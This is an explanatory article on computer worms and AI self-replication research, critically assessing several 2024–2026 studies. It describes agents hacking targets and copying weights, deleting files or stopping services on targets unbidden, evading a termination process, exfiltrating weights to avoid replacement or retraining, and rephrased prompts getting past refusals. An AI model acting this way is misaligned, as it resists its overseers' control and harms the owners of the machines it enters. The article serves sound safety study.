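Mirai spread in 2016 through home routers, security cameras and similar devices, mostly by trying factory-set passwords that owners had never changed. The devices it infected took orders from an operator, which made it a botnet as well as a worm. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) covers seven months of its activity. Mirai took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, according to figures from the paper reported in eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. It then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, climbed to 600,000 at the end of November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. The hosting company OVH reported attacks of more than a terabit per second, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT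 Botnet*.

A single logistic curve cannot produce that second climb, because the growth equation assumes a fixed N. Mirai's author published the source code in the autumn of 2016, and other people made versions that could reach additional kinds of device. Antonakakis and colleagues describe how these variants changed over time and competed for the same machines. They also stress that beginners' methods could hijack enough cheap devices to threaten even very well defended websites. Botnets such as Kimwolf still take over household electronics.

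WannaCry, which appeared on 12 May 2017, encrypted the files on Windows computers and demanded payment to unlock them. It spread using a US National Security Agency hacking tool that the Shadow Brokers had published in April, although Microsoft had already released a patch in March. By some estimates, it infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England had to cancel appointments.

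Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the WannaCry worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address that same day, for about ten dollars, so that he could track the infections. WannaCry checked the address before doing anything else and quit if it got an answer, so the spread largely stopped within hours. Hutchins had not known that this would happen, and it did not help people whose files the worm had already encrypted. Versions without the check soon appeared. Many computers stayed unpatched, so NotPetya could use the same weakness a month later.

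### Worms in software registries

Recent worms have spread among programmers through packages, the small pieces of ready-made code that most software relies on. Developers download packages from public registries, the largest of which for the JavaScript language is npm. In September 2025 the US cybersecurity agency warned that a worm known as Shai-Hulud had compromised more than 500 npm packages (CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*, 2025). The worm searched a developer's machine for login credentials and sent them to the attacker. It then logged in to npm as that developer and inserted its code into the developer's own packages, according to a New Zealand government alert (NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem*, 2025). Anyone who installed one of those packages could then be infected too.

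Such a worm spreads along the links between developers rather than by probing random addresses, so the growth equation fits it poorly. The number of new infections varies enormously between victims, from none for a developer who publishes nothing to the thousands that the maintainer of a popular package can cause at once. The ChainDrop campaign of August 2026, which used a variant of Shai-Hulud, began with the account of a single maintainer whose packages had about 127 million downloads a week. It reached 444 packages with more than two billion combined monthly downloads, according to IT Pro's *Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again*. The number of infections must have been far smaller, since automated systems download the same packages repeatedly, and mostly in clean versions.

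The attacks have become more frequent. A second wave of Shai-Hulud followed in November 2025. When another worm of this type turned up in 19 packages in February 2026, Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) still called it a rare example. In May the group behind Shai-Hulud published its source code, and new variants have kept appearing since. Attackers also released 639 malicious package versions within an hour that month, according to Woollacott's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026). By late September one worm had got into npm and PyPI, the main Python registry, at the same time, according to Antipov's *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* ("One worm captured npm and PyPI at once", 2026).

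A registry's operator can delete an infected package for everybody, an advantage defenders lacked against Slammer. On 8 October 2026 researchers detected an infected version of a package from the company Tensorlake about 11 minutes after its release, and npm removed it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). Detection can take much longer. Later that month researchers found another npm worm in 42 code repositories belonging to 11 owners, with traces of activity going back to July, as IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reports. Woollacott describes a more worrying case, in which code that researchers had already documented got back onto npm after 111 days, despite new malware scanning.

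Deleting a package doesn't stop the attacker from using stolen credentials, so victims have to cancel those too. The worm in the Tensorlake package had a countermeasure that could, under some conditions, erase a victim's files if someone cancelled the stolen credentials, so a hasty clean-up could do more damage than the infection had.

### Why the worms did not keep growing

Each worm could get in only by the methods its author had programmed. Nimda, which spread in September 2001, probably had the most varied set of its time. Staniford and colleagues list at least five methods, including email, infected web pages and the back doors that Code Red II had left behind. This variety made Nimda hard to keep out, but it could not add new methods. Shai-Hulud depends less on any particular software flaw because it collects new credentials as it spreads, but it can use only the kinds of account that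 its authors programmed it to use.

The pool of vulnerable machines also shrank, though much more slowly than defenders wanted. Slammer ran out of new machines to infect within minutes, but Code Red's pool shrank over weeks as owners patched, and Mirai lost five-sixths of its peak population in three months. Worms also gained new targets as people connected unpatched machines and developers created new credentials.

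A worm could get past these limits only if a person wrote a new version. Somebody corrected Code Red's faulty address list within a week, and other programmers extended Mirai once its code was public. Staniford and colleagues also foresaw worms that would accept updates from their creators after release, as Conficker later did.

The February 2026 worm contained a first attempt to automate some of this work. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026), it included a component for having a language model rewrite the worm's code to avoid detection, but this was switched off in the packages that researchers found. If it had been running, it would have changed the code's appearance, as polymorphic viruses did decades earlier, but a person would still have had to supply any new way of breaking in.

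## Can an AI model copy itself to another machine?

An AI agent might find new ways into a computer without a programmer's help, but to spread it must copy far more data than a worm does. Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as much as the Slammer worm, and needs powerful graphics processors (GPUs) to run. Nevertheless, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the model broke into another computer and set up a working copy of itself there.

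A complete copy takes five stages:

1. The agent reaches another machine over a network.
2. It gains the right to run software there, for example by renting the machine, using a password or breaking in.
3. It transfers its weights, along with the supporting software that turns the model's output into actions.
4. It starts inference on the new machine, so that the copy responds to requests.
5. The copy repeats the process on a further machine.

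A model cannot normally read its own weights (Hintze, 2026, *Self-Replicating Language Models*), but an agent that can run commands can copy the file that holds them. Like the copying unit in von Neumann's machine, it doesn't need to understand what it copies. Agents built on a proprietary model such as Claude or GPT usually cannot reach that file, because the model runs on its developer's servers. In principle, a model could instead train a successor on its own output. Hintze tried this with one of the smallest pre-trained language models, and the successor acquired only part of the original's knowledge. Hintze concluded that the method is currently infeasible for large models, both technically and economically.

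An agent's *capability* is whether it can complete these stages when told to, and its *propensity* is whether it tries to without being told. Deliberate release requires only capability, because a person gives the order, but rogue replication requires both.

### Early tests

In 2023 Megan Kinniment and colleagues, at the group that became METR, published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* and coined the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation". They gave AI agents a set of tasks, one of which was to install GPT-J, a small open-weight model, on a rented cloud machine. The agents could carry out simple operations and outline plausible plans for harder ones, but they struggled with long sequences of steps.

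RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025, divided self-replication into four domains: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing a model on new hardware, and keeping it running there. It had 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the families, but the score was the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts would score just over 50%. AISI also tested the tasks separately, whereas an agent that copies itself has to get through all of them in a row. If it has a 70% chance of completing each of five stages, it finishes only 17% of the time. AISI concluded that the models it tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

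Success rates on AISI's replication tests then rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to figures cited by Air and colleagues. They also note that companies have given this ability less formal weight. Autonomous replication was originally one of Anthropic's thresholds for stricter safeguards, but the company had dropped it by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a model's release.

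A high score can also result from a loose definition of replication. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five tasks, ranging from duplicating a file to placing the agent's code in a neighbouring *container*, an isolated compartment that behaves much like a separate computer. The models succeeded in 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task, or 65%. But each container had only a gigabyte of disk space, too little even for GPT-2's three gigabytes of weights, so the agents were copying their code but not the model. The ranking is also hard to interpret, because the scoring formula rewards speed and economy as well as success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed two tasks and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed all five, yet they received the same overall score.

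### The Fudan University studies

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested most of the sequence at once. In their first preprint, from December 2024, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B copied itself in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in nine, according to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* In March 2025 the group extended the work to 32 models. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) counted a copy as a success only if it was running, had the same functions as the original and did not depend on it. Eleven of the 32 models produced at least one such copy in ten trials.

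The researchers told each agent to replicate itself as a new running instance in a container and gave it the login details. The container had its own GPU and ran on the same physical server as the agent. The agent could run commands and had a folder containing its weights, its code and scripts for starting the model, but no instructions for putting them together. The researchers had also left some items off the list of required software, so the agent had to work out what was missing. It had 40 minutes, or two hours if the model was large. A trial succeeded if the model and its supporting software were both running in the new container and the copy answered a greeting.

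The agents therefore did not have to search for a machine or break into it, but they still had to solve some problems in the remaining stages. In one successful trial, the agent did not know how to start the model's server. Its guess failed, so it read a file to find out why, then searched the disk until it found the right program.

Larger models generally did better. Mistral Large, with 123 billion weights, and Qwen2.5-32B each succeeded in seven trials out of ten. A version of Qwen with 14 billion weights, small enough for a personal computer, succeeded in three. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 11% to 60%.

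OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their more advanced models could complete few of the steps involved. Pan and colleagues suspected that the companies had not brought out the models' full abilities, perhaps because of the agent software they used. This is plausible, but the companies also set different tasks. For instance, they asked the agent to install another, smaller model, whereas the Fudan agents had access to their own start-up scripts.

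Pan and colleagues then made the target more difficult for Qwen2.5-72B, one of the most successful models. They removed basic software, occupied the network connections that the copy needed, or left too little disk space. The agent still copied itself, in some cases by shutting down services that were in its way or deleting files on the target to make room, although nobody had told it to damage anything. Such an agent could do harm merely by spreading, as Slammer did.

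In Pan's more recent experiments, agents also hacked into remote computers before copying themselves, according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026).

### Breaking in and then copying

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran more than a thousand trials that combined a break-in with copying. They connected two containers by a closed network. One held the agent and a set of model weights, and the other ran a web application with a deliberate security flaw. A single prompt named the target, without describing the flaw, and told the agent to break in, collect the login details stored there and have the model copied across. A trial succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

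The open-weight models copied their own weights. The agents built on Claude and GPT had no access to theirs, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model | Weights copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
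| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

Press reports, including The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, emphasised the rise in success rate from 6% to 81% within a year. Those figures compare Claude Opus 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and neither model was copying itself. The best result for a model copying its own weights was 33%, by Qwen3.6-27B. GPT-5.4 refused the task in more than half of its runs, and counting those runs as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%. Refusals are a weak safeguard, however,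 because different wording sometimes got round them, and anyone who has an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing.

All three Claude versions gained full control of the target in almost every run. Opus 4 transferred the weights in only 8 of its 36 runs, whereas Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of the 36 runs it didn't refuse. The targets were already easy to enter, so the rise to 81% reflects progress in moving a model and getting it to work.

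Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They usually saved a successful copy and restarted it against a target with a different flaw. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, they rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. The model and its successive copies reached the other three without human help in 2 hours and 41 minutes, each passing the prompt to the next. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

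A self-copying model could spread even with a low success rate. At 6% per attempt, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor. Successful copying took 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts take equally long, each copy would produce more than one successor on average if it ran for more than about 8 to 17 hours before somebody removed it, provided suitable targets never ran out.

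Palisade's public simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets. With the success rate measured for Claude Opus, it produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder. At that rate the number of copies doubles every 53 minutes, which is slower than the Code Red worm spread. Palisade describes the result as an upper limit, because an agent on the real internet would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough GPUs, and good defences would stop most attempts immediately.

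### Easy targets and heavy files

The test machines were much less secure than a well-run company's servers. The researchers had given each application one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as software that detects intruders. Each application also stored a password for the machine it ran on, which Air and colleagues acknowledge is rare on real websites. Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about AI escaping human control.

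Air and colleagues reply that the hacking skills of AI models are improving anyway, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. This is a reasonable defence, since most of the models failed at the later stages. But it means the study provides little evidence about how often an agent would get that far outside a laboratory. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to be finding a reachable, vulnerable machine with suitable GPUs, and they did not test this.

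Another objection is that somebody would notice the transfer. Sending 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, and about 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Hintze expects the size of current large models to make covert spread easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this.

Air and colleagues are less confident about detection. Large transfers are routine at sites that run AI models, and the agents moved the files in different ways, so defenders could not look for one pattern. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, although the researchers had not suggested it. Each copy took an hour at most. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues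 cite.

Which side is right probably depends on the machine. A small firm's web server would attract attention if it suddenly received 119 gigabytes, but it probably has no GPU that could run the model. The machines that could run it are more often in places where people move models around every day. Palisade's tests included no defender trying to catch the agent, so they don't show how often a defender would succeed.

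The files are also getting smaller for a given level of ability. Qwen3.6-27B did better than Qwen3.5-122B with less than a quarter as many weights, and it runs on a single GPU that costs one or two dollars an hour to rent. Anthropic has since warned that models may soon be able to replicate without data centres (Reuters, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, 2026).

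The tests provide strong evidence that several open-weight models can copy themselves when told to, if they have a weakly protected machine with the right hardware, and that at least one can continue through several machines. The tests have not yet shown that a model can find such machines for itself and keep spreading while defenders try to remove it.

### Do agents copy themselves without being asked?

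The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents would start more copies of themselves to cope with load when their instructions did not ask for replication. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the agents had to keep an online service running on a cluster, a group of computers managed as a single system, while demand on the service changed.

The next edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a threat of termination. An automated process repeatedly shut down instances of the agent's service to free up resources. Adding instances to the same group helped only temporarily, because the process kept removing them. To escape, the agent had to set up a separate group that the process would leave alone.

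Eighteen of the 21 model variants started at least one new instance in some runs, but only seven ever escaped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped in 70% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Qwen2.5-72B started new instances in 80% of its runs but never escaped, because it kept adding them to the group that was shrinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash started more than three instances in 80% of its runs but escaped in only 20%.

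These results are weaker evidence of a propensity to self-replicate than they first appear. The agent was told that its "primary mission" was to keep its service continuously available, that the number of instances might fall, and that it must take "appropriate measures" if this happened. It also had permission to start services on the cluster, and a human administrator with the same orders might have done the same thing.

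Some of these copies also probably don't count as replication. Liu and colleagues' definition includes copying the model's weights, but the weights of Claude and GPT-4o stay on their developers' servers, so agents using those models can only have duplicated the service that calls the model. The test shows that many agents will copy a service when this helps with an assigned goal, not that an agent will decide on its own to leave.

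*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) used a similar threat of termination. According to Air and colleagues' summary, more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure. The same doubts apply, because its agents were also maintaining a service on a cluster.

Pan and colleagues report one case of what they call self-exfiltration without explicit instructions. They gave Qwen2.5-72B a file announcing that a new version would permanently replace it, and asked it to analyse the file and keep the system operating through the upgrade. The agent copied its old version to another server. It worked out the copying for itself, but the researchers had asked it to keep the system operating.

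In another trial, the researchers told the agent to prevent its process from being killed, and it set up a background program that restarted it whenever someone shut it down. Wired combines this trial with the main experiment, reporting that 11 of 32 models replicated when given prompts like "prevent yourself from being killed". According to the paper, the researchers directly ordered those 11 models to replicate and gave the prompt about being killed to only one model, in a single run.

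Experiments by other groups come closer to unprompted behaviour, although the researchers set up the situations that provoked it. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and others in which advanced models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Also that year, Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition, which suggests that the supposed threat to its values contributed to the behaviour.

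AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as models became more capable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos broke out of a test environment in 2026, but Air and colleagues note that it did not transfer any weights. The lack of attempts in testing is reassuring about how models typically behave, but it cannot rule out rare attempts. If an evaluator saw none in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 attempts in a million similar runs.

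Air and colleagues expect agents to become more inclined to copy themselves as companies train them to pursue longer tasks. An agent is more likely to finish a long task if it keeps running and controls more resources, so training that rewards finishing could also reward behaviour that protects the agent from shutdown. This is still a prediction, but the Shanghai tests give it some support, because many agents made copies of a service when given the ordinary instruction to keep it online.

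## Could an AI worm live on hijacked hardware?

In most replication tests, researchers supplied the computing power, but an AI worm on the open internet would have to take it from the machines it infects. Two 2026 studies examined how it might do so. A team led by the University of Toronto released an AI worm into an isolated network built to resemble a company's, and Anthropic tested small models on cheap household devices.

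### Carrying a model or calling a service

An AI worm can get its reasoning from a model that a company runs, or it can carry an open-weight model with it and run that model on hijacked machines.

A worm that calls an AI company's service can be small and still use the strongest models. It could get access by stealing customers' login details, as TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* explains. But every request passes through the company's servers, so the company can refuse it or close the stolen account. Closing a shared account stops all the copies that use it, but if each copy steals its own account, the company has to find them separately.

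No provider can cut off a worm that carries its own model, but such a worm has to find enough memory and processing power. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Compressing each weight to half a byte loses some accuracy and reduces this to 13.5 gigabytes, which is still more than three times the memory of a TV box with four gigabytes. The worm would have to find a machine with more memory, use a smaller model or split the model across several devices.

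### The Toronto worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that runs its AI model on machines it has hijacked. When the worm takes over a machine with a large GPU, it installs the model there, and copies on weaker machines send their requests to that machine. A hijacked camera can therefore run the worm's code while a server elsewhere in the building runs the model. The worm uses an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

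The test network had 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and smart devices. The worm started from one compromised machine and had no information about the others. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started working copies on 20.4. The longest chains of infection reached seven generations. Guan and colleagues state that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified.

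Attempts to take control of a machine succeeded 44% of the time. In two-thirds of the failures, the model chose a suitable method but made a mistake carrying it out, such as a syntax error. Other copies of the worm then retried the same machines. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, five attempts per machine would have captured 94% of the machines. The worm had captured only 70% after a week, so some machines were probably much harder to capture than others.

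Every weakness in the network was a published flaw or a common mistake such as a default password, so the worm did not have to discover new kinds of flaw. Guan and colleagues point out that most real attacks also rely on known weaknesses. They added three machines with flaws that became public after the model's training, and gave the worm access to published information about them. It took control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three flaws, that information included instructions for exploiting them. The test therefore shows that the worm could apply new instructions, but not that it could work out an attack from a description alone.

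Even so, this removes one limit on earlier worms, which could gain new ways to break in only when a person wrote a new version. Guan and colleagues also argue that AI worms would change the economics of attacks. Skilled attackers can tailor a break-in to one target, but their time is expensive, so they focus on valuable victims. Older worms spread almost for free but could use only the methods built into them. An AI worm could tailor each attack, and its victims would pay for the computing.

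Much of the Toronto worm's ability came from the software around the model. The researchers divided an attack into phases, wrote tools for routine jobs and supplied a library of guidance, from which the software picked passages relevant to the situation. The worm started a copy on 88% of the machines it controlled, but only with tools built for that purpose. Without them, the model kept making errors installing what the copy needed. Guan and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations underrated small models by testing them with simpler agent software. Pan and colleagues suspected the same of the companies' replication tests. Because the worm relied so heavily on this software, somebody who wanted to release one like it would need to do a good deal of skilled programming as well as download a model.

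The network was easy to infect. Every machine had at least one weakness and could reach every other, and none ran software to detect or block an attack. On a real network, the worm would waste time on machines it could not enter. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness and the worm spent equally long on all of them, each new infection would take about ten times as long.

Even under these conditions, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed. In the growth equation for ordinary worms, doubling the number of infected machines doubles the rate of new infections, at least early on. The Toronto worm did not speed up like this, perhaps because the network was small and the easy targets soon ran out. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate a doubling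 time for a larger outbreak.

The main runs also did not test whether the worm could operate on stolen hardware. The researchers had too few GPUs to give each simulated network its own, so all the copies used their shared pool. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the spread look faster than it would be for a worm that started with a single GPU. In a separate test on machines with real GPUs, the worm set up its own model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). This is good evidence that it could acquire its own computing power, though no single run showed it spreading for a week on hijacked hardware alone.

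Guan and colleagues claim that the worm would keep working if any subset of the infected machines were disabled, but this holds only while the remaining copies can reach a machine that runs the model. The test network had five machines designated as having GPUs. If a real network had five and the worm had no outside help, defenders could stop it from using the model by disconnecting those five, although the other infected machines would still need cleaning.

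The paper omits the model's name, most of the worm's tools and parts of its reasoning procedure. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* confirms that anyone can download the model. The researchers have restricted the code to their own team and are working with the university on a way for vetted outsiders to apply for access. They also chose not to develop ways to hide the worm, and it left regular traces that a monitoring system could look for. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore judges the experiment to be stronger evidence that an AI worm can adapt than that it can operate unnoticed.

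The worm rewrote its own code several times after a failed attempt, although nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers concluded that they could not trust software inside the infected machines to contain it, so they placed the barriers outside those machines. They also checked each infection independently, because a worm that can edit its code can produce false logs.

### Small models on household devices

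A worm that needs an 80-gigabyte GPU could run in companies and data centres, but in few homes. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) reports experiments with much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman work in Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI. They argue that a worm running on household devices would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

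In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, got inference running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, these included small hobbyist computers, Macs, a gaming PC and processors for data centres. So a small model can cope with varied hardware, but several of these machines are far more powerful than a smart oven.

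24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* ("AI could learn to spread without human intervention") reports that the researchers also gave new agents records of what earlier ones had done, and the success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. An agent could therefore help its copies by leaving them notes.

Another experiment split Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with about 26 billion weights, across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together they produced 0.39 tokens per second. A *token* is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so the boxes took roughly 2.6 seconds over each one. In a day they would produce

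0.39 × 86,400 ≈ 33,700 tokens,

or some 25,000 words. That is plenty for writing emails, but an agent uses up tokens quickly as it plans, issues commands and corrects its errors. Suppose that breaking into one machine takes 300 calls to the model, in line with the hundreds that the Toronto worm needed, and that each call produces 500 tokens. The 15 boxes would need about four and a half days for one attempt. At the Toronto worm's success rate of 44%, they would break into a new machine about every ten days.

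The speed would probably be lower outside a laboratory. The 15 boxes shared a local network, which Tom's Hardware notes helped considerably. Few households own 15 TV boxes, so a worm would have to link boxes in different homes. If the boxes worked in sequence and each handover took an extra 50 milliseconds, a token would take 3.3 seconds instead of 2.6. If they had to exchange data many times per token, the delay would be much longer.

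The last experiment tested whether a model could spread from device to device. The researchers set up eight emulated Android devices in a data centre, each with an open connection that required no password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights, spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the fifth.

However, GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and weaker model, on each device rather than copying itself. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the emulated devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. According to Tom's Hardware, none of the other open-weight models in the test could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed them. The smaller models were allowed to ask a larger one for help but could not make good use of this option.

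Tom's Hardware concludes that the study has not shown a small model copying itself across consumer hardware. Models small enough to fit on the devices can't yet do the whole job. Qwen3.6-27B, which is within the size range that Anthropic calls small, did copy itself in the tests by Air and colleagues, but it ran on data-centre GPUs. The unsolved problem is getting a model to do this on hardware as weak as a TV box.

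### From one copy to two million devices

Anthropic used Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, to estimate how far an AI worm could spread. Most of the devices were off-brand Android TV boxes, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). Kimwolf had human operators and ordinary code, but its size shows how many poorly protected devices there are to infect.

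If every 15 devices hold one copy of the model, two million devices hold

2,000,000 / 15 ≈ 133,000 copies.

That takes 17 doublings from a single copy, since 2¹⁷ is about 131,000. The total time depends on the doubling time, which nobody has measured for such a worm. Anthropic did estimate that the TV boxes would need 71 to 150 hours to set up inference on a new host with Gemma, and 28 to 51 hours with the smaller Qwen model.

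To turn a set-up time into a doubling time, suppose that each copy makes one attempt every T hours and that an attempt succeeds with probability p. After T hours there are on average 1 + p times as many copies, so the number doubles every

T × ln 2 / ln(1 + p) hours.

The doubling time is T if every attempt succeeds and 2.4T if one attempt in three succeeds. The improvement from earlier agents' notes, which raises p from 45% to between 61% and 84%, would shorten the doubling time by 22% to 39%.

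| Assumed doubling time | What it would correspond to | Time for 17 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 23 minutes | The Code Red worm in 2001 | 6.5 hours |
| 1 day | A worm faster than any of Anthropic's estimates | 17 days |
| 71 hours | Gemma's shortest set-up time, with every attempt succeeding | 50 days |
| 150 hours | Gemma's longest set-up time, with every attempt succeeding | 106 days |
| About 7 days | 71 hours per attempt, with one in three succeeding | 4 months |
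| 44 days | 71 hours for each of 15 boxes, one after another | 2 years |

The last row matters because a new copy of Gemma needs 15 boxes. Growth would be very slow if the worm had to work out the set-up separately on each one. If the boxes were all the same model, it could work out the set-up once and repeat the commands on the other 14, which would bring the doubling time much closer to 71 hours.

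All of these times assume that new targets never run out. In the growth equation, a worm that starts with one copy in a pool with room for 133,000 copies fills only half the pool after 17 doubling times, and needs almost seven more to reach 99%.

Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years, even at 28 hours per device. That figure adds up the work of all the copies, and 133,000 copies running at once could do that much work in about 17 days.

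A bigger difficulty for the worm is keeping copies running long enough to reproduce. With a doubling time of about a week, each copy produces a successor every ten days or so, and the population shrinks if copies last less than that on average. A copy spread over 15 boxes stops working when any one of them drops out. Suppose a hijacked box stays available for 100 days on average before somebody unplugs, resets or replaces it. The first of 15 will then drop out after about 100 / 15 = 6.7 days. That gives a reproduction number of about 0.65, so the worm would die out. It could avoid this by storing each part of the model on several boxes, but then each copy would need more boxes.

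Two million boxes would also provide little computing power. At 0.39 tokens per second each, 133,000 copies would produce about 52,000 tokens per second. Anthropic estimates that this is equivalent to roughly 40 H100s, a type of data-centre GPU. A single server often holds eight H100s, so anyone who wanted AI computing power could more easily rent five servers. The greater danger would be that so many devices could flood websites with traffic, as Mirai's did, and that the botnet would be hard to remove.

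### Would an attacker build it this way?

Using a model to break into every device is inefficient, because most of the work is the same each time. Tom's Hardware suggests a hybrid worm that handles routine steps with ordinary code and uses a model only when something unexpected happens. Not every infected device would then have to store or run a model. The worm would need the model only for the first device of a new type, and could spread to others of that type at nearly the speed of ordinary malware.

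A hybrid that sent its weights to only a few well-equipped machines would also be harder to notice. According to TechRadar, Anthropic expects a worm that carries its weights to reveal itself by sending files of several gigabytes to newly infected devices and by causing traffic between machines that normally have no contact. Such a worm would have to choose between spreading fast and staying hidden.

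Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech has studied worms since the early 2000s and helped write the main study of Mirai. He told Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he expects self-replicating models to appear, but that their form and consequences are open questions. He noted that Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, although people had to adapt the code to each new type of processor. AI could take over that work. Bailey expects this to change the economics of attack and defence without making anything new possible. He did not find Anthropic's demonstration of it compelling, because the network was emulated and breaking in was trivial. He also called the description of the models as self-replicating "somewhat of a misnomer", partly because a model split across many devices does not behave like a classic worm.

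The threat could be serious even if Bailey's economic point holds. The need for skilled work has limited how many kinds of device botnets can exploit. Without that limit, botnets could become larger and more frequent, even if each attack looked familiar. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois similarly told AFP that the biggest present danger is people using AI to improve their attacks, ETV Bharat reports. He found Anthropic's results unsurprising but warned that nobody had independently verified them.

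Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was more dismissive. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), he called the study an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" and said that running a small model on cheap TVs was not a security crisis. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how powerful people think AI is, and its chief executive had warned of a persistent AI botnet the month before. But most of the figures that make the threat look remote, including the 0.39 tokens per second and the 40 GPUs, come from the study itself. Martin's criticism applies better to the claim that such worms may be months away than to the experiments.

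### The forecast for the end of 2026

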